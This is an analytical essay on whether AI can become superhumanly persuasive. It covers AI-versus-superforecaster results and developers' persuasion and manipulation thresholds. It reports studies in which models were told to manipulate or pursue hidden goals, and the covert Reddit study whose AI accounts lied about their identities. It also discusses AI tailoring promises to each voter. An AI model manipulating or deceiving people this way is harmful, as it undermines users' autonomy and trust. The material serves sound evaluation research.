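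The sceptics next claim that high ceilings are rare and occur mainly in formal systems with clear rules, objective scores and little noise. In mathematics and chess, a tiny group can outperform everybody else. Medicine and law have moderately high ceilings, and getting rich depends on both skill and luck. Political forecasting is a doubtful case, since many experts do badly at it and even the best forecasters have an advantage only over fairly short periods. Persuasion takes place in a noisy social world, so the sceptics expect its ceiling to be low.

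The absence of visible large differences in skill among politicians does not show that political skill has a low ceiling, because election results are noisy. Large differences are easy to see in chess because games have clear results and players play thousands of them. If equally large differences existed among politicians, ten elections each would be too few to reveal them. Some domains may therefore appear to have higher ceilings partly because skill in them is easier to measure.

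A stronger version of the premise is that in a chaotic system, small unknown details soon have large effects, so each increase in intelligence adds less foresight than the last. A brilliant adviser may help a politician a good deal with next week's speech but very little with a plan for the next decade. One reply is that general intelligence helps people in nearly every field, even among the most successful. The sceptics accept this only in part, because the link is weaker in some fields than in others. The evidence for it also comes from comparing humans with each other, so it can't show how far the benefit continues beyond the human range.

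The last premise is that people resist persuasion. Unlike chess pieces, listeners who suspect manipulation may argue back, leave or warn their friends. Hypnosis seems to work mainly on people who want it to work. In the UK policy experiments, however, disagreement alone did not stop the AI. Its lead over humans was larger among listeners who started out less favourable, at 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 for someone three-quarters of the way up. The second listener had less room to become more favourable, which may explain part of the difference, and neither had much reason to suspect manipulation.

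People who think an AI could be much more persuasive than the best humans cite personal data as one thing it could exploit. An AI that had read everything a person ever posted might predict better than their friends which arguments would persuade them. So far the evidence for this is poor, since tailoring arguments to each person made little difference in the experiment with 42,000 people. But the models in that experiment had far less information about their listeners than a company with years of their private messages would have.

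The other is inconsistent preferences. Suppose Greta prefers a job in Paris to one in Rome, Rome to Oslo, and Oslo to Paris. If she would pay £100 for each change, someone could offer her the three swaps in turn, take £300 and leave her where she started. Real people's inconsistencies are less tidy, and most people would notice by the second time round. Still, a persuader who knew that someone's answer depended on the wording of the question could choose the wording that gave the desired answer.

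Both ideas apply to individuals more than to crowds. A politician giving a speech has to say the same thing to everyone, which is why so many speeches are vague. Some people who accept a low ceiling for mass messages therefore expect a much higher one for private conversation. An AI could in principle hold a separate conversation with every voter and agree with each of them. But voters talk to one another, and a candidate whose software had promised higher taxes to some and lower taxes to others would be in trouble once a few of them compared messages.

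### From car salesman to control of behaviour

People who argue about "superpersuasion" often have different degrees of it in mind. A scale that one forum writer proposed in 2026 separates them.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Matches the best car salesman at a local dealership |
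| 3. Charismatic leader | Gets people to devote their lives to a new cause, as the most persuasive people in history did |
| 4a. Personalised leader | Does the same with a great many people at once, using whatever suits each of them |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Produces any action the listener's body can perform |

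Some humans have reached Level 3, so it is possible in that sense, though they may have needed help from circumstances. Rasputin had great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, but they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. He had less influence over other Russians, some of whom murdered him. Cults of personality also relied on posters, parades and control of the press, which an AI doesn't automatically get. Nor can an AI offer most of what human persuaders trade for agreement, such as money, status or affection from another person. It might make up for this by being useful, since people who already ask an assistant for advice on everything have given it some of a leader's authority.

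Moving from level 3 to 4a requires many copies and some tailoring. The main doubt is whether tailoring adds much. Advertisers already divide the public into groups, and people may not be different enough for a million individual messages to work much better than a hundred well-chosen ones. The number of conversations could matter more, and software has an obvious advantage there.

The argument for level 5 is that every action has some brain state that would cause it, so the right input might produce that state. Image-recognition programs have a similar weakness, since someone who knows a program's internal numbers can make tiny changes to a picture that cause a chosen mistake. Researchers have also started and stopped seizures in rats by activating particular neurons with light, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and shine it directly on the brain. A seizure is a breakdown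 of normal activity, which is presumably much easier to cause than a walk across the room to pick something up. An AI with only words would have to work out the state of a particular brain from a little text, predict how it would respond, and then steer it with a little more text.

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but his example makes the hardest possible request in only ten words. It is evidence against level 5, but not much evidence about what a trusted adviser could do over a year. The writer who proposed the scale would be surprised by anything above 4a, which seems a reasonable cutoff. Levels 3 and 4a extend what people are known to have done, while 4b and 5 depend on mechanisms that nobody has shown to exist in humans.

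### Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes the passage in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), usually disagrees with the pair but says he has never found a decisive answer to this argument.

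The forecasting prediction is much easier to test, because events settle who was right. The standard measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Before the November 2026 US Senate election in Iowa, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance. The betting site Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and Polymarket scored 0.32. Over 16 Senate races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored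 Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Those averages count the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win; a Republican win there would make the superforecasters' lead larger. Sixteen races on one day are a small sample, especially when the same national swing affects all of them.

The Brier score also gives a precise meaning to irreducible error. Suppose the available information justifies a probability *p*, and a forecaster says *f*. Then, on average:

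- Expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, which no forecaster can reduce, and the second comes from the forecaster's own error. If the true probability *p* is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. Most of both scores comes from chance. It would take about 660 independent questions like this to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a real advantage can go undetected in a tournament with a hundred questions.

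### AI against superforecasters

AI caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026 on ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, 0.101, and projected that models would draw level in late 2026. They did so in July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By then, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events and depend less on looking up data.

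Good Judgment, which organises superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the humans last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically and accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) also points out that forecasters see the current market price before they answer market questions, so they can do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on the site in August, human and AI, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie between them on these questions may mean only that both stayed close to the price.

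The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest without either problem. Ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the humans' forecasts. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. On each question the bots' score is:

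- Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero is a tie. The right-hand column below converts the averages into a typical gap in probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave to what happened, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
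| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' summer lead was far too small to distinguish from chance. In the individual rankings, four professionals were still ahead of every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

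Bots have done at least as well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with humans. One came third in the spring, and on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By November, Alexander considered AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

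*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting this is premature, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans, and a tie is consistent with that. The two seasons of near-ties at Metaculus could be the start of a plateau at the human level. They could equally mean that AI is in the process of overtaking humans, and the margins of error are too wide to tell which. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

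There is a way to look for room at the top without waiting. When two forecasters differ by *d* on a question, the Brier score of their average forecast is:

- Score of the average = average of their two scores − *d*²/4

If two equally accurate forecasters disagree, neither has reached the limit, because the average of their forecasts beats both. With forecasts of 60% and 80%, the average is better by 0.01. The two best bots in the spring contest did better as a pair than the best one did alone, so even the leader had room to improve. That room may be small, however, because averaging forecasts that differ by five percentage points gains only about 0.0006, which Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably consider too small to be meaningful.

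AI's advantage may also lie in speed, price and volume rather than accuracy on a single question. One of Alexander's test forecasts took an AI system five minutes, drew on 212 sources and cost $8. A team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Alexander attributes this partly to the AI's ability to bet on hundreds of markets a week. AI may be far ahead of any person in profit, or in good forecasts per week, even if each forecast is no more accurate.

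The most useful forecasts for politicians are conditional ones, such as what will happen if the party changes its leader or drops a policy. Alexander lists such forecasts among the questions on which AI still has to prove itself. They are hard to score because only one of the alternatives happens.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has hardly been tested. The large experiments measured opinions about policy, which are not actions and are rarely against the listener's interest. Giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children is an action that costs the giver money, but many people want to help children and would not regret it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI got people to make purchases or adopt conspiracy beliefs. These come closer to testing the prediction, though a purchase may be a good one and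 a false belief may never lead to action.

A direct test would require researchers to harm people, or at least try to. It would also require a comparison with swindlers and cult recruiters, who have the most training in getting others to act against their own interests, but no university will hire them. Their results outside the laboratory are a poor guide because few people count their failures.

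The prediction also depends on what counts as someone's interest. A woman who gives her savings to a church may think it the best decision of her life, while her children think a preacher has robbed her. Researchers could avoid this disagreement by designing a game whose rules make one choice plainly worse, and testing who is better at talking players into it. But the stakes would have to be small, so players might give in because losing 20p doesn't matter to them.

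AI's success at changing opinions casts doubt on the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave. If trained humans were near the limit of persuasion in general, AI should not have clearly beaten them on policy questions. The limit could still be much lower when the listener has something to lose.

### Small differences among humans

Another argument for a low ceiling is that people differ little in how well they persuade. If talent, practice and £1,000 prizes make little difference to how persuasive someone is, there may be little room for skill.

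The policy experiments allow a rough check. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much true ability varied within each group of human persuaders. Pooled across the groups, the standard deviation was about 0.7 points. The strongest group, the coached debaters, averaged 9.7 points. If the pooled figure applies to them and their abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 such debaters would score about 12.0 points, 2.3 above the group's average. The AI models averaged 13.9 points, which is more than the human results alone might have suggested was possible.

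The figure of 0.7 is uncertain. The groups' separate estimates differed, and the one for the debaters before coaching was zero, because chance affects each person's results far more than ability seems to. Even if the figure were exact, the reasoning would still be flawed. Human persuaders all type at roughly the same speed and can recall only so many facts in a minute and a half. Their results differ because some use those abilities better than others, so we can't infer from the spread what someone without those limits could do. The AI won by producing long, well-informed replies at once, which the humans couldn't do.

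When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Two very different persuaders reaching the same score is weak evidence of a ceiling of roughly ten points under those conditions. It is weak because the AI was still trying to persuade by supplying plenty of information, which suits long messages, and a model trained to persuade in 50 words might have done better.

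Speed helps only up to a point, because the other person has to read the replies. People would probably stop reading if an AI sent 3,000 words at a time. If any gains remain, the largest may therefore come from something other than speed, such as conversations that continue for months.

### Skills without a cheap score

Even if persuasion leaves much room above the best humans, AI may have trouble learning to persuade that well. A chess program can cheaply play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. Language models get very little practice of this kind at persuasion. They learn about people mostly by reading, which may teach them to predict what people do without teaching them how to change it. To practise properly, a model would need either many human listeners or a cheap substitute, such as other AI models playing the listeners. The substitute might have different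 weaknesses from people, so a model could become expert at persuading other models without becoming much better at persuading people.

Testing persuasion on human listeners costs far more than testing a chess program, but a leading AI company could afford it. Participants in the policy experiments earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £2.80. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, a developer would need about 9,800 conversations with each of two versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. That comes to around £55,000 in wages. Improving a model through hundreds of such comparisons would cost millions.

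Companies also have a free source of data. Some people who discuss politics or personal decisions with chatbots eventually write that the chatbot has convinced them, and a developer could look for what tends to come before those messages. These users are not a random sample, and some are only being polite. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues treat this kind of data as dangerous. They released only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts marked with how much each listener's views changed could help someone train a more persuasive model.

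The results are the best reply to the argument from training, because they suggest that a skill that is hard to score can improve as a by-product of improving skills that are easy to score. The AI models that beat the debaters were general-purpose systems instructed to supply information. They were apparently persuasive because of their knowledge and fluency, which developers were already improving for other reasons.

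The argument still applies to parts of politics where knowledge is not the main difficulty. Holding a coalition together may depend on judging whom to trust and when to give way, and it can take years to learn whether a decision was right. Human politicians also get little feedback on these skills, so even the best may be far below what is possible. An AI would have the same problem unless its general reasoning could make up for the lack of feedback.

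## Forecasting superhuman ability in open-ended domains

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) quotes him as adding that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes". Altman set no date and defined neither ability, so anyone who scores the forecast has to supply both definitions. The table shows how much the score depends on them.

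| Meaning of superhuman persuasion | Meaning of superhuman general intelligence | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions more than expert strangers do in a short text chat, at the AI's own speed (reached) | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers (not reached) | Right about the order |
| Doing so at human length and speed (not reached) | Beating specialists on most written tests of knowledge and reasoning (arguably reached) | Wrong |
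| Changing votes or behaviour in ordinary life more than the best human persuaders could (untested) | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers (not reached) | Undecided |

Even the forecast in the first row specifies only the order of events, with no length of time for "well before". If AI overtook people at every task in 2028, forecasters could still argue about whether a two-year gap was long enough. The forecast is also compatible with the lack of visible effects in elections, because it is about what AI is "capable" of, and an AI can have an ability that nobody uses.

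Altman probably meant something stronger than the first row, because a lead of a few points in paid text chats would hardly produce very strange outcomes. In October 2025 he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. An assistant that gradually shifted its users' views without anyone planning it would matter, but a contest against debaters wouldn't detect it.

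### Bestsellers and hit songs

Some forecasters avoid the word "superhuman" and ask about events instead. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods FAQ. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which asked when AI could write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" and when it could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 and produce it as a complete audio file. The survey counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

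In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reworded an earlier team's questions so that events could settle the answers. They asked when an AI's novel would actually reach the bestseller list and when its song would reach the Top 40, with the achievement made public (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

| Survey | Bestseller milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A lab could produce fiction good enough for the list | 2049 |
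| 2019 | An AI's novel reaches the list | 2034 |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | About 2038 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | About 2030 |

The last two dates come from The Decoder, a technology news site. The 2019 date is 15 years earlier than the 2016 one, although the 2019 milestone is harder to meet. Some of the change may be noise, since only 27 people answered the bestseller question in 2016, compared with around 250 per task in 2023. The date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and got 2049. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the same answers but took the median of the curves' parameters, and got 2059.

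The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of producing a hit song by late 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to produce both the song and the bestseller, among other tasks, within ten years.

The song milestone was still unmet under its 2019 wording in early August 2026. "Rubberz" had reached number 58, and Stereogum calls it the first AI-generated hit to enter the Hot 100, so no earlier one can have made the Top 40. AI has probably met the milestone under its 2016 wording, because a song that reached number 58 can't be far below Top 40 standard and a leading lab could make thousands of attempts. But no chart can confirm this, since the 2016 wording is about what a lab could do.

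*Daggermouth* comes closest to the bestseller milestone, but it made USA Today's list rather than the one used in the surveys, and it is unclear how much of the novel an AI wrote. Whether a lab could write a bestseller on purpose is still a matter of judgement.

Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to resolve, but they concede that they couldn't achieve all three at once. They also checked the 2016 forecasts, which implied that about four milestones would be met by the start of 2022. Two had been, both of them games (poker and a set of Atari titles), and the difference is within the margin of error. AI could perhaps also write a good high-school history essay by then, but Zhang and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested the latest models on this. Even a milestone with a clear win condition may not get a serious attempt. Researchers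 had expected AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds by about 2021, but it still hadn't, possibly because no large lab had tried.

### Letting a panel decide

Human judgment can also settle a forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts on its LEAP panel to predict how the panel would vote at the end of 2030 on whether slow, moderate or rapid progress best matches what has happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

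On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to that reading, and the institute corrected it. The two figures can be very different, because the average would be 23% whether every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" or every expert was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, and so expected it to lose the vote.

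This rule guarantees an answer as long as the panel still exists in 2030. But the answer will reveal little about novels, because a panellist could choose "rapid" based on the research and the cures while thinking AI fiction is poor.

### What a hit would prove

An AI song can chart without being exceptionally good, and an excellent one can fail to chart because of a ban or because listeners refuse to play it once they know AI made it.

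A forecaster can treat a chart position like an imperfect medical test. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to write songs as good as the best human hits by 2030. If it can, she expects an AI song in the Top 40 with a probability of 60%. If it can't, she still expects one with a probability of 30%, because of fame, curiosity and promotion. Then:

- Probability of the ability after a hit = 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%
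- Probability of the ability after no hit = 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 36%

Now suppose the charts ban most AI songs, so the chance of a hit falls to 10% if AI has the ability and 5% if it doesn't. If no AI song charts, her estimate of the chance that AI has the ability falls only from 50% to 49%. A confident prediction that no AI song will reach the Top 40 by 2030 may therefore reflect expectations about chart rules rather than doubts about AI's ability.

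Somebody also has to establish whether AI made the song. The rapper behind "Rubberz" posted its separate instrumental and vocal tracks as proof that he hadn't generated it with AI, but another producer showed that software can split any finished song into such tracks. *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026) reports that the rapper admitted using AI in August 2026, after months of denials. A question about AI songs on the Hot 100 that closed in July and relied on the artist's word would have been resolved incorrectly. A good rule for resolving such questions would allow some months for evidence to appear, name who decides, and state how much of the work a human may do.

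### One claim rewritten as three questions

The forecast "AI will be superhuman at persuasion by 2030" doesn't specify a measure, opponent or margin. Each column below turns it into a question that a test completed by the end of 2030 could answer.

| | Preference | Expert judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Readers say which of two 600-word speeches is more persuasive | Fifteen campaign directors, trial lawyers and debate judges rate chat transcripts independently | Change in agreement on a 0–100 scale, six months after one chat |
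| Comparison class | The best of ten speechwriters who have worked for heads of government | Fifty debaters who have reached the semi-finals of a major international competition | The same fifty debaters |
| Conditions | Same brief; the human has two hours and no AI; 2,000 voters read without knowing the authors | Same length and speed for both sides; judges don't know who wrote what or whether it worked | Paid listeners, 2,500 on each side; the AI writes at its own length and speed |
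| Margin | Readers prefer the AI's speech at least 64% of the time, a lead of 100 Elo points | The AI's average rating is above every debater's, and the panel's reliability is at least 0.70 | The AI leads by at least 2 points |

The organisers should choose the best speechwriter in a first round and use new readers for the contest with the AI. Otherwise they may pick someone who was just lucky. They should also set a standard for how well the humans prepare. For the debaters, that standard comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 56 debaters included four world champions and averaged nearly nine years of competition. The researchers paid them £30 an hour to study the issues, for about eight hours each. If nobody runs one of the tests, the question about it should be void, because a "no" would suggest that AI had failed.

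The sample size determines how reliably the outcome test distinguishes leads above the margin from leads below it. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated lead will typically be wrong by about 0.7 points. An AI with a true lead of 3 points would then pass about 92% of the time, one with a lead of 2 points half the time, and one with a lead of 1 point about 8% of the time.

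The evidence is most favourable on preference. Individual lay readers preferred a fine-tuned model's prose to that of trained writers about 70% of the time, above the margin, and people preferred the Habermas Machine's group statements to those of human mediators. But these experiments covered literary imitation and compromise, respectively, and neither included leading speechwriters. Since the models in both experiments are now old, "yes" looks likely.

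There is almost no direct evidence on expert judgement. Experts have compared AI and human fiction, but in the persuasion experiments listeners rated the persuaders. The tie at equal length and speed suggests that the models in that experiment would have difficulty beating all fifty debaters. A "yes" would also show only what professionals admire, which may not be what persuades people, since political professionals predicted the effects of messages barely better than chance.

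Current AI would probably fail narrowly on outcomes. Its lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points five to ten months after the conversations. Those persuaders included ordinary people as well as the debaters, so the lead over the debaters alone may be smaller. Better models could gain another half a point or more by 2030, unless nearly all of the effect of one chat fades within months. Tadepalli also cites an experiment in which AIs talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and moved opinion several times as much as typical political advertisements do. This supports a large immediate effect, but advertisements are much easier to beat than fifty debaters.

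A forecaster could reasonably answer the three questions with 85%, 60% and 50%. If she gave a single figure for the original sentence, nobody could tell which question she was answering.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the word

Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, possibly including him. Someone who expects that and someone who expects a lasting 3-point lead over humans can both predict superhuman persuasion by 2030. Two people who expect exactly the same events can also disagree about whether AI persuasion will be superhuman by then.

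One test is to ask both forecasters the original question and then the specified ones, and see how far the gap between them shrinks:

- Share of the disagreement due to wording = 1 − (average gap on the specified questions / gap on the original claim)

Suppose Hanna gives the original claim 90% and Igor gives it 20%, a gap of 70 points. If they differ by 5, 10 and 15 points on the three specified questions, the average gap is 10, and about 86% of their disagreement was about the meaning of "superhuman". If they differ by 60, 50 and 40 points, the average gap is 50, so about 29% of their disagreement was about the word and the rest was about AI. The test can mislead if none of the questions captures what one of them meant, so each forecaster should be able to add another.

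A second test is to have forecasters assume a particular result and predict what would follow. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about several hypothetical results on AI's ability to speed up AI research. The same method would work for persuasion. Hanna and Igor could suppose that an AI led the debaters by 5 points after six months, then say whether they would call it superhuman and how many votes it could win for a campaign. If their vote estimates differ, they disagree about what AI can do outside an experiment, but if they differ only on whether to call it superhuman, they disagree about the word.

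Wording can shift forecasts by decades. The 2023 survey asked one random group of researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every occupation. The first group gave an even chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Some respondents may have read the second question as asking when employers would adopt the machines, or may have become more cautious after thinking about particular jobs first. The answer format also mattered. For the question about tasks, respondents who had to name a year gave a date 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied one 34 years away. Two forecasts that are decades apart may therefore reflect differences in how the questions were asked rather than disagreement about AI.

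Much of the argument about whether today's AI is superhuman at persuasion is about what "superhuman" means, since writers such as Tadepalli and Linch accept similar laboratory results but label them differently. Forecasts for 2030 involve more disagreement about AI itself, such as whether better models or widely used assistants will get people to listen outside experiments, so two forecasters could accept every definition in the table and still make different predictions about the next election.

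## Testing for dangerous abilities that have no score

A company about to release an AI model can't wait for forecasters to agree on what superhuman persuasion means. Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Developers can define a threshold by comparing the model with people or existing tools, or by the amount of harm it could cause, and the choice affects which models cross it.

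### What developers and governments have written down

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI graded a model by the kind of human persuasion it could reproduce at almost no cost.

| Level | Standard | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Leading models are well past this |
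| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Nobody has measured such a person |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest | Hardly tested; about half of opponents held out in short chats about policy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards. Leading models now out-persuade both random people and debaters, but the scale has no level for debaters, so an evaluator would have to guess whether beating them counts as "high". OpenAI called the critical level a "superhuman persuasive threat", but a model could out-persuade everyone alive and still not reach that level if many listeners resisted.

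OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. OpenAI now tracks a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, without naming the one it fails. Severity is a likelier reason than novelty, since a manipulated election may kill nobody and the harm has no obvious dollar value. AI persuasion probably meets the novelty criterion, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if the tools of 2021 couldn't achieve it at the same cost, and AI differs from human persuaders most in cost.

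OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly restrict what customers do. They should help against a campaign that breaks the rules and gets caught, but less against a model that shifts its users' views without anyone asking it to.

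Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he praised the original framework for including persuasion, which he said similar frameworks at other labs lacked. His account implies that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no persuasion threshold in spring 2025.

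Google has since adopted an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so the threshold depends on harm and existing tools rather than human ability. A model that persuades less well than a good canvasser could still cross it if enough people used the model. Google argues against very costly security for such models because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

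EU rules on manipulation also focus on harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

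The UK's AI Security Institute lists human influence among the risks it studies, but its role is to measure those risks, not to set limits for developers. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) explains why the institute prefers randomised trials to automated tests. Automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's answers, but the effect of those arguments depends on the reader and what they already thought. The institute studies deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate abilities, and compares AI with control groups and, in some trials, with human experts.

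### Testing for harm without causing it

Google DeepMind's own trials show how far a test can get towards a threshold based on harm. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of one-sided information cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some chats. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and back it with money.

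The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, and it used manipulative tactics when told to. But how often it used them did not consistently predict its success. A developer who only counted such tactics could therefore misjudge their effect, but could miss failed attempts to manipulate by measuring only the effect. Results also varied by subject and country, so a reassuring result on health advice in Britain is weak evidence about financial advice in India.

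Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used small stakes as a stand-in. They call their outcome "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" success because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the trials as part of the same effort as the exploratory threshold, but somebody still has to judge how large an effect on small commitments would imply severe harm. The trials had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether the model is superhuman, although Google's threshold doesn't require it to be.

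### Two percentiles from one forum

OpenAI's contractors rated arguments for quality and put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. According to Linch, the covert Zurich study put it at about the 98th, based on how often it changed people's minds. The researchers abandoned that study after a backlash.

The contractors judged other people's debates, whereas the forum's users decided whether to give up their own opinions. The live accounts' lies, such as posing as a rape victim, may also have persuaded readers who believed them, without making the arguments seem stronger to the contractors.

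Part of the gap may be purely statistical. The contractors rated single arguments, while the Zurich team ranked whole accounts, whose good and bad luck partly averages out. Suppose the model's argument beats a random user's argument 78% of the time, quality follows a bell curve, and lasting differences between users account for a quarter of the variation. Measured in standard deviations of single arguments:

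- Model's lead over the average user = 0.77 × √2 = 1.09
- Spread of users' long-run averages = √0.25 = 0.5
- Model's percentile among users = Φ(1.09 / 0.5) = 98.5%

So the same skill could place a model at the 78th percentile on one test and the 98th on the other. The figure of a quarter is invented, and many users post too rarely for luck to average out, but the two results need not conflict.

Neither percentile shows superhuman ability, since even at the 98th, about one user in fifty did better. A percentile also can't go above 100, so a model slightly better than every user would get the same score as one vastly better.

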